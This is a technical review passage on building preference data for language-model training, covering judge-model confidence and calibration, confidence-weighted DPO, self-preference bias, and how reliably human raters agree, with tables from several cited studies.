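Asking the judge to reason step by step before choosing made its probabilities a poor measure of confidence. The judge usually stated in its reasoning which reply was better, so the letter that followed got a probability near 0 or 1 even when the choice was close. Kumaran found the same problem with the final answers of reasoning models. Training on these extreme labels made the assistant's replies more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% helped more.

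Limiting labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 helps by restraining the reward model, but it doesn't identify which labels are reliable. If nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, nearly every label becomes 0.4 or 0.6, and a clear case looks the same as a doubtful one. To recover the difference, a developer could have the model judge each pair several times, with a new chain of reasoning each time, and use the share of judgments that favor A as the label, but this takes several times as much compute.

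### Asking about one answer at a time

In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) had models judge each answer separately to avoid position bias. In their method, implicit preference optimization, the model is given a yes-or-no question suited to the type of prompt, and the answer's score is the model's probability of "Yes", rescaled against "No". In one example, a correct program for the Fibonacci sequence scored 0.67, and a version that returned 2 instead of 1 for the second number scored 0.35.

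The method was tested on RewardBench, a collection of prompts with one preferred and one rejected answer each. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which each judge gave the preferred answer the higher probability. The last column uses a written rating of up to five points instead of the probability.

| Judge | Chat | Code | Mathematics | Safety | Average | Written rating, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
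| Llama-3.2-1B | 64.4 | 52.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.6 | 73.9 | 55.0 | 87.9 | 69.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3 | 83.1 | 56.2 | 93.2 | 77.7 | 49.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3 | 70.9 | 96.2 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 17.4 |

The written ratings were less accurate than chance largely because the model often gave both answers the same number, and the accuracy formula gives no credit for ties. Breaking ties at random would raise the ratings' accuracy. The main advantage of the probabilities is therefore that they rarely tie.

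Mathematical skill does not easily explain the results in the mathematics column, where a Llama model with 1 billion parameters beat a Qwen model with 7 billion by 32 points. The preferred and rejected solutions may differ in style as well as correctness, and some judges may respond to the style. The wording of the questions given to the judge also mattered a great deal. When Garg and colleagues gave Qwen questions meant for other types of prompt, its accuracy on mathematics fell to 21.5%, so it ranked the rejected solution higher almost four times out of five.

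They then used the method to make preference pairs. Two models each wrote four answers to each of 4,000 prompts, and DPO trained them to prefer the answer with the highest probability of "Yes" over the one with the lowest. Mistral-7B's average over five tests rose from 50.8 to 54.4. It rose to 53.1 with pairs ranked by a separate reward model and fell to 48.0 with pairs ranked by written ratings. (The paper gives 53.5 as the average before training, but the five scores it lists average 50.8.) For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward model's pairs did slightly better, at 14.9 against 13.2.

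Each test had only 500 questions and each model had one training run, so the small differences between the method and the reward model could be noise. The experiment also used only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. It shows that a model can rank its own answers usefully, but not whether a larger gap between two answers' scores means a more reliable label.

### What wrong labels do to the data

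Suppose a judge reverses each label with the same probability ε. If people would prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability *p*, the share of labels that favor answer 1 will be:

$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

A label favors answer 1 when people prefer answer 1 and the judge labels it correctly, or when people prefer answer 2 and the judge reverses the label. If people prefer answer 1 with probability *p* = 0.9 and the judge reverses labels at a rate of ε = 0.24, the share of labels favoring answer 1 is 0.24 + 0.52 × 0.9, or about 0.71. Random errors pull every preference toward 0.5 but don't change which answer is ahead, as long as ε is below 0.5.

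A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, describe a variant of DPO that does this, called robust DPO. Its loss for a pair is:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here ℓ(*y*_w, *y*_l) is the ordinary DPO loss and ℓ(*y*_l, *y*_w) is the same loss with the label reversed. The robust loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on correct labels. But dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies the noise, by a factor of almost two when ε is 0.24.

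This correction uses one flip rate for the whole dataset. Confidence can improve on that if it separates pairs with low flip rates from pairs with high ones. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs. It is confident about 600 of them and labels 90% of those correctly. It is unsure about the other 400 and labels 55% of those correctly. That makes 540 + 220 = 760 correct labels, or 76%. If the developer discards the unsure pairs, accuracy rises to 90%, but only 600 pairs remain.

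The earlier rule of thumb, that *n* pairs with label accuracy *a* are worth about *n*(2*a* − 1)² verified ones, shows whether this is a good trade:

| Use of the pairs | Approximate value in verified pairs |
|---|---|
| All 1,000, weighted equally | 270 |
| The confident 600 only | 384 |
| All 1,000, weighted by 2*a* − 1 | 388 |

Discarding the unsure pairs raises the value of the dataset by about 40%. Keeping them with a small weight (0.1, compared with 0.8 for the confident pairs) raises it slightly more. The calculation assumes that errors are random and that all correct labels are equally useful for training. But the confident pairs may be the easiest ones, and so the least useful for training. A strict cutoff can also leave too few pairs, as it did in the sweep of vote thresholds on MATH.

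### Weighting pairs by confidence

In Afzali and colleagues' method, confidence-weighted preference optimization, a small model labels pairs for a larger one:

1. The small model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score, trains on 30% of a dataset's human-labeled pairs using the Bradley-Terry model.
2. It scores both answers in each of the remaining pairs, and the answer with the higher score *r* becomes the preferred one.
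3. The larger model trains on those pairs, with the loss on each pair multiplied by a weight.

The weight is:

$$C = 2\,\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 1$$

*C* is 0 when the two scores are equal, 0.46 when they differ by one point and 0.91 when they differ by three. If σ(*r*_w − *r*_l) is calibrated, meaning that it equals the true probability that the label is correct, then *C* equals 2*a* − 1, the weight used in the last row of the table above.

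The small models were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 125 million and about 500 million parameters. Their labels were used to train OPT and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. These labels matched human ones on only 63% to 69% of pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Increasing the Qwen judge from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised average agreement with human labels surprisingly little, from 62.5% to 65.7%.

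Afzali and colleagues used a separate reward model to compare each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the trained model's answer got the higher reward. The next table shows the scores when they kept only the pairs with the largest margins and used no weights. Each figure averages the results for helpfulness, harmlessness and the two combined.

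| Training pairs | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 30% | 70.0 | 66.9 |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| Most confident 75% | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| All pairs | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| All pairs, human labels | 65.7 | 60.4 |

The score rose as the cutoff became stricter, even though the training data shrank. This is fairly direct evidence that labels are more useful when the judge's margin is larger.

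Keeping all the pairs and weighting them by confidence did better still, averaging 72.3% over both models, compared with 68.5% for keeping only the most confident 30%. About half of that lead came from one case, Qwen2.5-7B trained for helpfulness. Giving almost no weight to undecided pairs seems important. When the weight was the probability σ(*r*_w − *r*_l), which never falls below 0.5, Qwen's average dropped from 72.7% to 69.4%.

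Some low-weight pairs offered little to learn from, such as one in which both replies were "You're welcome." But the judge was also confident in some labels that contradicted the human ones, with weights from 0.91 to nearly 1. Afzali and colleagues chose these examples because the labels disagreed, so the examples do not show how often such cases occur or which label was right.

### Do 20% of the human labels beat all of them?

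In the abstract published in the conference record, Afzali and colleagues claim that their method with 20% of the human labels beats ordinary DPO with 100%. In the list of advantages on their project page, they make that claim for 30% of the labels and call the method still effective with 20%, but they repeat the 20% claim further down the page.

The paper's results support the 30% version better. With 30% of the labels, the method beat full human labeling in seven of eight comparisons. Its average lead was 2.4 points for OPT-1.3B and 5.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. The exception was OPT-1.3B on the combined HH-RLHF data, where human labels scored 71.9% and the method scored 69.9%. The paper's opening figure, however, presents that combination as a win for the method.

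The 20% claim is based on a score of 70.3% against 69.7%. This 0.6-point lead is too small to show a real difference, because each model was trained only once and scores typically varied by 1 to 5 points across different parts of the test set.

A deeper problem with the measure is that labels barely better than coin flips can do as well as human labels. An earlier method, which Afzali and colleagues used for comparison, trains the small judge differently, and the resulting Qwen judge matched human labels on only 52.6% of the combined HH-RLHF pairs. Yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% after training on that method's labels and 71.1% after training on human ones. The score must therefore depend heavily on something other than how often the labels match human ones.

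Differences in the models' starting points may be part of the explanation. Before preference training, each model learned to reproduce the preferred answers, which depended on where the labels came from. A model can score well if its starting point was poor. Scores for human labels also vary between experiments, from 61.8% to 71.1% for the same Qwen model and collection of pairs, a larger difference than most of the gains.

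Two other comparisons give the method some support. Qwen2.5-7B's answers after confidence-weighted training beat its answers after training on human labels more than half the time on all four datasets when the reward model compared them directly. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method's win rate in the main experiments was about three points higher on average than the better alternative's. But models did the scoring in all these comparisons, so the results don't directly measure what people prefer.

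The method reduces the need for human labels but still requires some. For HH-RLHF, training on 30% of the data takes about 21,000 human comparisons. When OPT-125M trained on 10% instead, its agreement with human labels on the combined set fell from 61.9% to 56.7%. On UltraFeedback, another of the datasets, even the labels in the "human" column came from GPT-4.

### New answers and old biases

The small judge did poorly when it had to label new answers during training. Qwen2.5-3B scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF when trained with the small judge and 85.3% when trained with a dedicated reward model. Both judges were built from half-billion-parameter Qwen models, so size does not explain the gap. Afzali and colleagues suggest that the new answers were too different from the ones the small judge had learned to compare. A developer who samples answers from the model being trained would face the same risk.

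Confidence weights also carry over any bias in the judge's training. In one experiment, the judge learned from a mixture of 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness comparisons instead of equal shares. The larger model's helpfulness score rose from 63.6% to 67.1%, while its harmlessness score fell from 60.5% to 56.1%. This drop was only slightly smaller than with the unweighted method.

### How well calibrated are model graders?

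Grading student work is a cleaner test of a judge's confidence because teachers' marks already exist. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models whether students' answers in science and chemistry met a given requirement. The models were right about 70% to 78% of the time. The researchers measured each model's confidence in three ways, by asking it for a number from 1 to 10, reading the probability of its yes-or-no verdict, and counting how many of five repeated verdicts agreed.

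The next table averages the results over three datasets. The small models have 4 to 20 billion parameters and the large ones 70 to 120 billion.

| Measure | Small models: ECE | Small models: AUROC | Large models: ECE | Large models: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.197 | 0.584 | 0.142 | 0.629 |
| Verdict probability | 0.226 | 0.566 | 0.242 | 0.640 |
| Agreement of five verdicts | 0.240 | 0.569 | 0.221 | 0.551 |

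Stated confidence was the best calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.166 over all the models, against 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for verdict probability. In the large models, however, verdict probability was slightly better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, though none of the measures did this well.

Collecting five verdicts per case gave the researchers little information, because all five agreed in 89.5% of cases. The other two measures were also mostly high, with 86% of their values above 0.8, so a seemingly strict cutoff could still accept most verdicts.

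In the study's best results, keeping errors to 5% meant discarding roughly the most doubtful 80% to 89% of verdicts. The judges were grading single answers, whereas in a comparison a general tendency to be too generous would cancel out between the two answers. Even so, the figures are a reason not to assume that a confident verdict is correct.

### Pairing answers by score gap

A simpler use of a judge's confidence is to keep a pair only if the scores are far enough apart. The LLM-jp-4 recipe does this with its thresholds of 6 for the top score and 2 for the gap. If four answers score 9, 8, 8 and 6, the answers scoring 9 and 6 become a pair. Scores of 8, 7, 7 and 7 produce no pair because the gap is too small, and scores of 6, 3, 3 and 2 produce none because the best answer scores too low.

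For safety prompts, Liu and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5 and required a top score above 3 and a gap of at least 1. If several answers tied for last, up to two could be used as rejected answers. The gap was used only to filter pairs, not to weight them in DPO.

Filtering like this can change the mix of training data. One collection of mathematics problems supplied 5,000 pairs for the smaller model when that model used little reasoning, but only 874 when it used a lot. The answers with more reasoning may have received more similar scores, though Liu and colleagues also removed very long answers.

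### Judges that favor their own style

Judge models also tend to favor text they wrote, which is called self-preference bias. This matters most when a judge compares its own answer with another model's. Suppose the other model's answer is better by 0.5 in reward, but the judge adds 3 to its own answer's reward because the style is familiar. The judge then prefers its own answer by 2.5. That corresponds to a confidence of 0.92 and a weight of 0.85, so confidence weighting would give this wrong label nearly full influence.

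If one model wrote all the candidates, a bonus applied equally to all of them doesn't change their ranking. A smaller bias can remain, because some answers may be more typical of the judge's style than others. In implicit preference optimization, where the same model writes and judges, this bias could favor the most typical answer even when a less typical one is better.

Using a separate judge doesn't always remove bias. For LLM-jp-4, gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the example answers that the models first learned to imitate. It also graded those examples, and only the ones with top marks in all five categories stayed in the data. The same model then scored the answers for the preference pairs. An answer that closely imitated gpt-oss-120b may have scored higher than an equally good one in another style, and no one could tell this from a large score gap.

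Swapping the order of the answers does not remove self-preference, because the judge favors its own text in either position. A developer can test for this by having the judge compare its own answers with another model's on questions with known solutions. If the judge picks the wrong answer more often when the other model is right than when its own answer is right, a judge from a different model family would be a safer choice.

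## Are human raters more reliable, and does their stated confidence help?

Human raters can judge qualities that a confidence score doesn't measure, such as tone and usefulness, but two raters disagree on about three in ten ordinary comparisons. Raters' stated confidence is informative, because reward models predict their clear preferences much better than their slight ones. However, discarding the labels that raters were unsure about has helped little. Raters, like confidence scores, can also favor a wrong answer that sounds right.

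### What people can judge

The confidence scores in most of the earlier sections estimate whether an answer is correct, but many prompts have no correct answer. If someone asks how to tell a friend that her novel is dull, two accurate replies can differ in tact, length and usefulness, which a correctness score doesn't measure. A judge model can choose between the replies, but its verdicts are useful only as far as they match what people want.

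Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. They can provide evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Or they can have the authority to decide, as a representative group, how the model should behave.

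Whether disagreement is a mistake depends on the raters' role. Two raters who disagree about where Yo-Yo Ma was born can't both be right. But if 60% of a representative group finds a joke harmless and 40% finds it offensive, that split is the result, and nobody has mislabeled anything. A label flip rate makes sense only if there is a fact to get wrong or a developer whose judgment settles the matter. Coyne recommends collecting labels for different qualities separately. For example, experts could judge accuracy and a representative sample could judge values.

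### How often do raters agree?

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of raters on 209 pairs of answers. One group had several rounds of training for the task, and the other came from the general public. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, which accounts for most of the disagreement, only one group called a tie.

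Yan and colleagues also report that GPT-4 agreed with the trained group on 64% of pairs, which they present as worse than the outside raters' 70%. The two figures aren't comparable, because they tested GPT-4 on 85 pairs chosen mainly from cases where the human groups disagreed. On those pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the outside raters 44% of the time.

Agreement has been similar in a much larger recent collection. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Researchers often convert such figures to kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

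$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here *A* is the observed agreement. Two raters choosing at random between two reports would agree half the time, so kappa is (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.43. Kappa was 0.50 for law and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts, where judgments depend less on facts.

Some judgments are even harder for people to agree on. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which argument was more persuasive only 56.0% of the time. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public datasets with several ratings for each pair of answers. In 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

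Agreement between two raters is not the accuracy of either one. If each independently picks the better answer with probability *a*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}\right)$$

Agreement of 71.4% would then mean that each rater is right about 83% of the time, a label flip rate of about 17%. The true accuracy is lower if raters share mistakes or if some pairs are harder than others. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests, P(True) reversed about 38% of labels, but the tests used pairs of right and wrong answers to reasoning questions, so the comparison is rough.

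The same calculation casts doubt on the research-report study's claim that 71.4% is a practical ceiling for a model trained on its labels. If three independent raters were each right 83% of the time, their majority would be right about 92% of the time, and a model that always picked the better report could match that majority just as often. On persuasiveness, a judge model matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a judge model's labels matched the majority of three raters on 81.3% of 400 comparisons of replies in dementia care, although the raters' kappa was only 0.52.

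Collecting more votes helps less than the formula suggests. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. A single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. Part of the remaining gap came from the researchers, who agreed with one another only 73% of the time on one set of comparisons. Their agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the pairs first, which means many of their differences were not fixed matters of taste.

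Reliability also depends on which people do the rating. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from crowd workers and language models with those of the human coders who had classified texts for 14 research papers. The models agreed with the coders more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, averaged 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowd workers.

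### Do raters agree with themselves?

Two raters may disagree because they want different things, but that doesn't explain why one person would rate the same answer differently on different days. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels record no preference at all. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion (non-attitudes). People also form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind (constructed preferences).

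The proposed test is to ask a rater for the same judgment again and see whether it changes. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, or reverse the order of the answers. The developer can also compare the rater's judgments on different items that involve the same value.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to public datasets in which people gave ratings from 0 to 100. They paired similar items that the same person had rated and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

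In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and reply were identical both times. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One rater gave a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

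In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others, so their inconsistency did not cancel out in an average, as random inconsistency mostly would. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The consistency test used only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better model.

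Preference pairs avoid some of this problem because a rater in a generous mood may score both answers ten points higher without changing their order, just as uniform overconfidence leaves a ranking unchanged. But a rater with no opinion about two greetings still has to choose one, so that label is close to random. Repeating items also won't reveal that a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "kind".

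### When raters say how sure they are

Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to compare two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. People use such scales differently, so the researchers set a confidence threshold for each labeler, above which they expected the labeler to agree with them 80% of the time. Average agreement over the whole training set was about 73%. Labelers therefore agreed with the researchers more often when they were more confident, although the paper doesn't give the agreement at each point on the scale.

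The researchers used only the more confident labels to choose among reward models. But leaving out the less confident labels during training made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

The earlier rule of thumb for the value of imperfect labels, *n*(2*a* − 1)², shows how this can happen. Suppose 600 sure labels are 80% correct, which makes them worth 216 verified pairs. Adding 400 unsure labels raises that value to 230 if they are 65% correct, but lowers it to 160 if they are only 55% correct. The unsure labels break even at about 63% correct. The small judge models in Afzali and colleagues' study did better with strict filtering, possibly because their unsure labels were closer to random.

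Meta collected more than a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023) and asked raters how strongly they preferred the answer they chose. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which Meta's reward models predicted the rater's choice.

| Test | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
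| Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |

The reward models predicted strong preferences well and the weakest ones barely better than chance. Raters also agreed more often when the answers were clearly different, although Meta's researchers give no figures for this. The weakest labels may be mostly noise, or may reflect real differences too subtle for the reward models to learn.

Strength of preference is also not quite the same as confidence. A rater can be certain that one answer is slightly better, and the lowest level of Meta's scale is used both when the difference is negligible and when the rater is unsure.

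Meta used these ratings in training by adding a margin *m* to the reward model's loss:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

Here *r*_w and *r*_l are the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers. The margin was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest level. A larger margin trains the reward model to give the two answers more widely separated rewards. Adding the margin raised overall accuracy on helpfulness only from 62.5% to 63.0%. Tripling the margins gave 62.9%, with slightly better results on clear pairs and slightly worse results on pairs where raters were unsure.

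Weak preferences became more common as the Llama 2 models improved, because raters increasingly had to choose between two good answers. Developers of stronger models can probably expect more weak preferences.

Raters' stated confidence doesn't always help. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and a judge model decided which of two stories was more similar to a third, and both stated their confidence. The judge matched people 92.8% of the time in the 69 cases where it gave its highest confidence rating. The people's confidence showed no consistent pattern. When the judge gave its second-highest confidence rating, it agreed moderately with unsure raters but only at chance level with confident ones.

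In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labeled texts, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their labels toward the model's, but didn't make them faster. A confident human label collected this way may therefore partly reflect the model's suggestion.

### Estimating reliability from disagreement

Developers can estimate how reliable raters are without asking them, as long as several people label the same pairs. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, adapt a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each pair has a true label, which can be a preference for either answer or a tie, and alternates between two calculations:

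1. Using the current estimate of how each rater behaves, it calculates the probability of each possible true label for every pair.
2. Using those probabilities, it estimates again how often each rater gives each label when a particular label is true.

Each round makes the observed labels more probable under the model, or at least no less so, until the estimates settle. This procedure is called iterative maximum likelihood estimation. The probability that *t* is the true label of pair *i* is:

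$$P(T_i = t) = \frac{\rho_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \rho_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

Here *y*_ij is the label that rater *j* gave pair *i*, *C*^(j)_{t,k} is the estimated probability that rater *j* gives label *k* when the true label is *t*, and ρ_t is the estimated share of pairs whose true label is *t*. A rater's reliability is the average over the three labels of *C*^(j)_{t,t}, the estimated probability that the rater is right when the true label is *t*.

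For example, suppose there are no ties, one rater is right 90% of the time, and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first prefers answer A and the others prefer B. If A and B are equally likely to be better at the outset, A has a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and B has 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is 0.144/0.180, or 80%, although a majority vote would choose B.

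Huang and colleagues' method then drops the pairs whose most probable label is a tie. On MultiPref, 29% of pairs were ties under this method, compared with 12% under a plain vote. The method gives the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable raters agree on them.

MultiPref also records how confident the raters were, which allows a direct comparison with filtering by stated confidence. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO. Each figure is the percentage of wins against a fixed GPT-4 model, as judged by another model.

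| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 39.51 | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Plain vote, least confident pairs removed | 38.67 | 36.08 | 45.20 |
| Estimated reliability | 40.74 | 38.30 | 46.60 |

Removing the least confident pairs helped slightly on two measures and hurt on the third. Estimating reliability improved all three by one to three points. But Qwen2.5-7B's score on Arena-Hard fell from 78.2% to 77.1% when it was trained with DPO in the same way. Huang and colleagues also tested the method on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, so they treated everyone who gave a pair's first rating as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The reliability estimates for that dataset therefore don't describe individual people.

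Even when reliable raters split evenly on a pair, the method gives it at least half the maximum weight. When Huang and colleagues let that weight fall to zero, the length-adjusted score was 35.54%, the same as for a plain vote. With Afzali and colleagues' judge models, however, giving undecided pairs almost no weight worked better. Huang and colleagues suggest that very small weights weakened the overall training signal, and their method had already removed many undecided pairs as ties.

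Estimated reliability measures how well a rater agrees with the others, and comparing raters with each other can't reveal an error that nearly all of them make. If four of five raters wrongly believe that Yo-Yo Ma was born in New York, the one who looks it up will seem unreliable on that question.

### Assertive wrong answers

An assertive tone is one source of such errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) instructed models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors that crowd workers found with those that experts found. The crowd workers trusted assertive answers more and were less likely to notice factual errors and inconsistencies in them. Asking for a less assertive style also raised the rate of refusal errors from 3.5% to 24%, so the instructions changed more than tone. But ratings of how assertive each answer was showed the same link between assertiveness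 and the errors people noticed.

An assertive tone seems to be a poor reason to trust a model's answer. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found almost no connection between how assertively a model writes and its internal certainty, with a rank correlation of 0.064. The program that measured assertiveness matched people's impressions fairly well (0.55), so the assertiveness readers perceived also revealed very little about the model's certainty.

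Raters can also prefer a less correct answer even when they can see the relevant information. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared 96 pairs of conversations and could see the source material for the answers. They called 39 pairs equally good. In 16 of the other 57, they preferred the conversation whose answer a judge model had scored as less correct. The sample is small, and the judge may have made mistakes.

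Human labels and confidence labels can therefore share an error. If a model repeats a misconception in most of its samples, that misconception gets a high agreement score. The model may also state it without hesitation, and a rater who shares the misconception or doesn't check will prefer it too. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, both the hurried rater and the agreement score ranked the New York answer above the plain answer "Paris".

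Agreement between a rater and a confidence score is weak evidence that a label is correct if both tend to make the same errors. Suppose the rater labels 80% of pairs correctly and the confidence score labels 70% correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 62% of pairs, and about 90% of those labels are correct. But if the confidence score is also wrong on every pair the rater mislabels, they agree on 90% of pairs, and only 78% of those labels are correct. Keeping only the pairs on which they agree would then give slightly less accurate labels than using the rater alone.

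Checking against a reference can catch these errors because the result doesn't depend on tone or on how often the model repeats a claim. A reliable biography lists Paris as the birthplace even if every sample and every rater chooses New York. References can be wrong too, but their mistakes are less likely to match the model's usual errors or the rater's preference for assertive answers.
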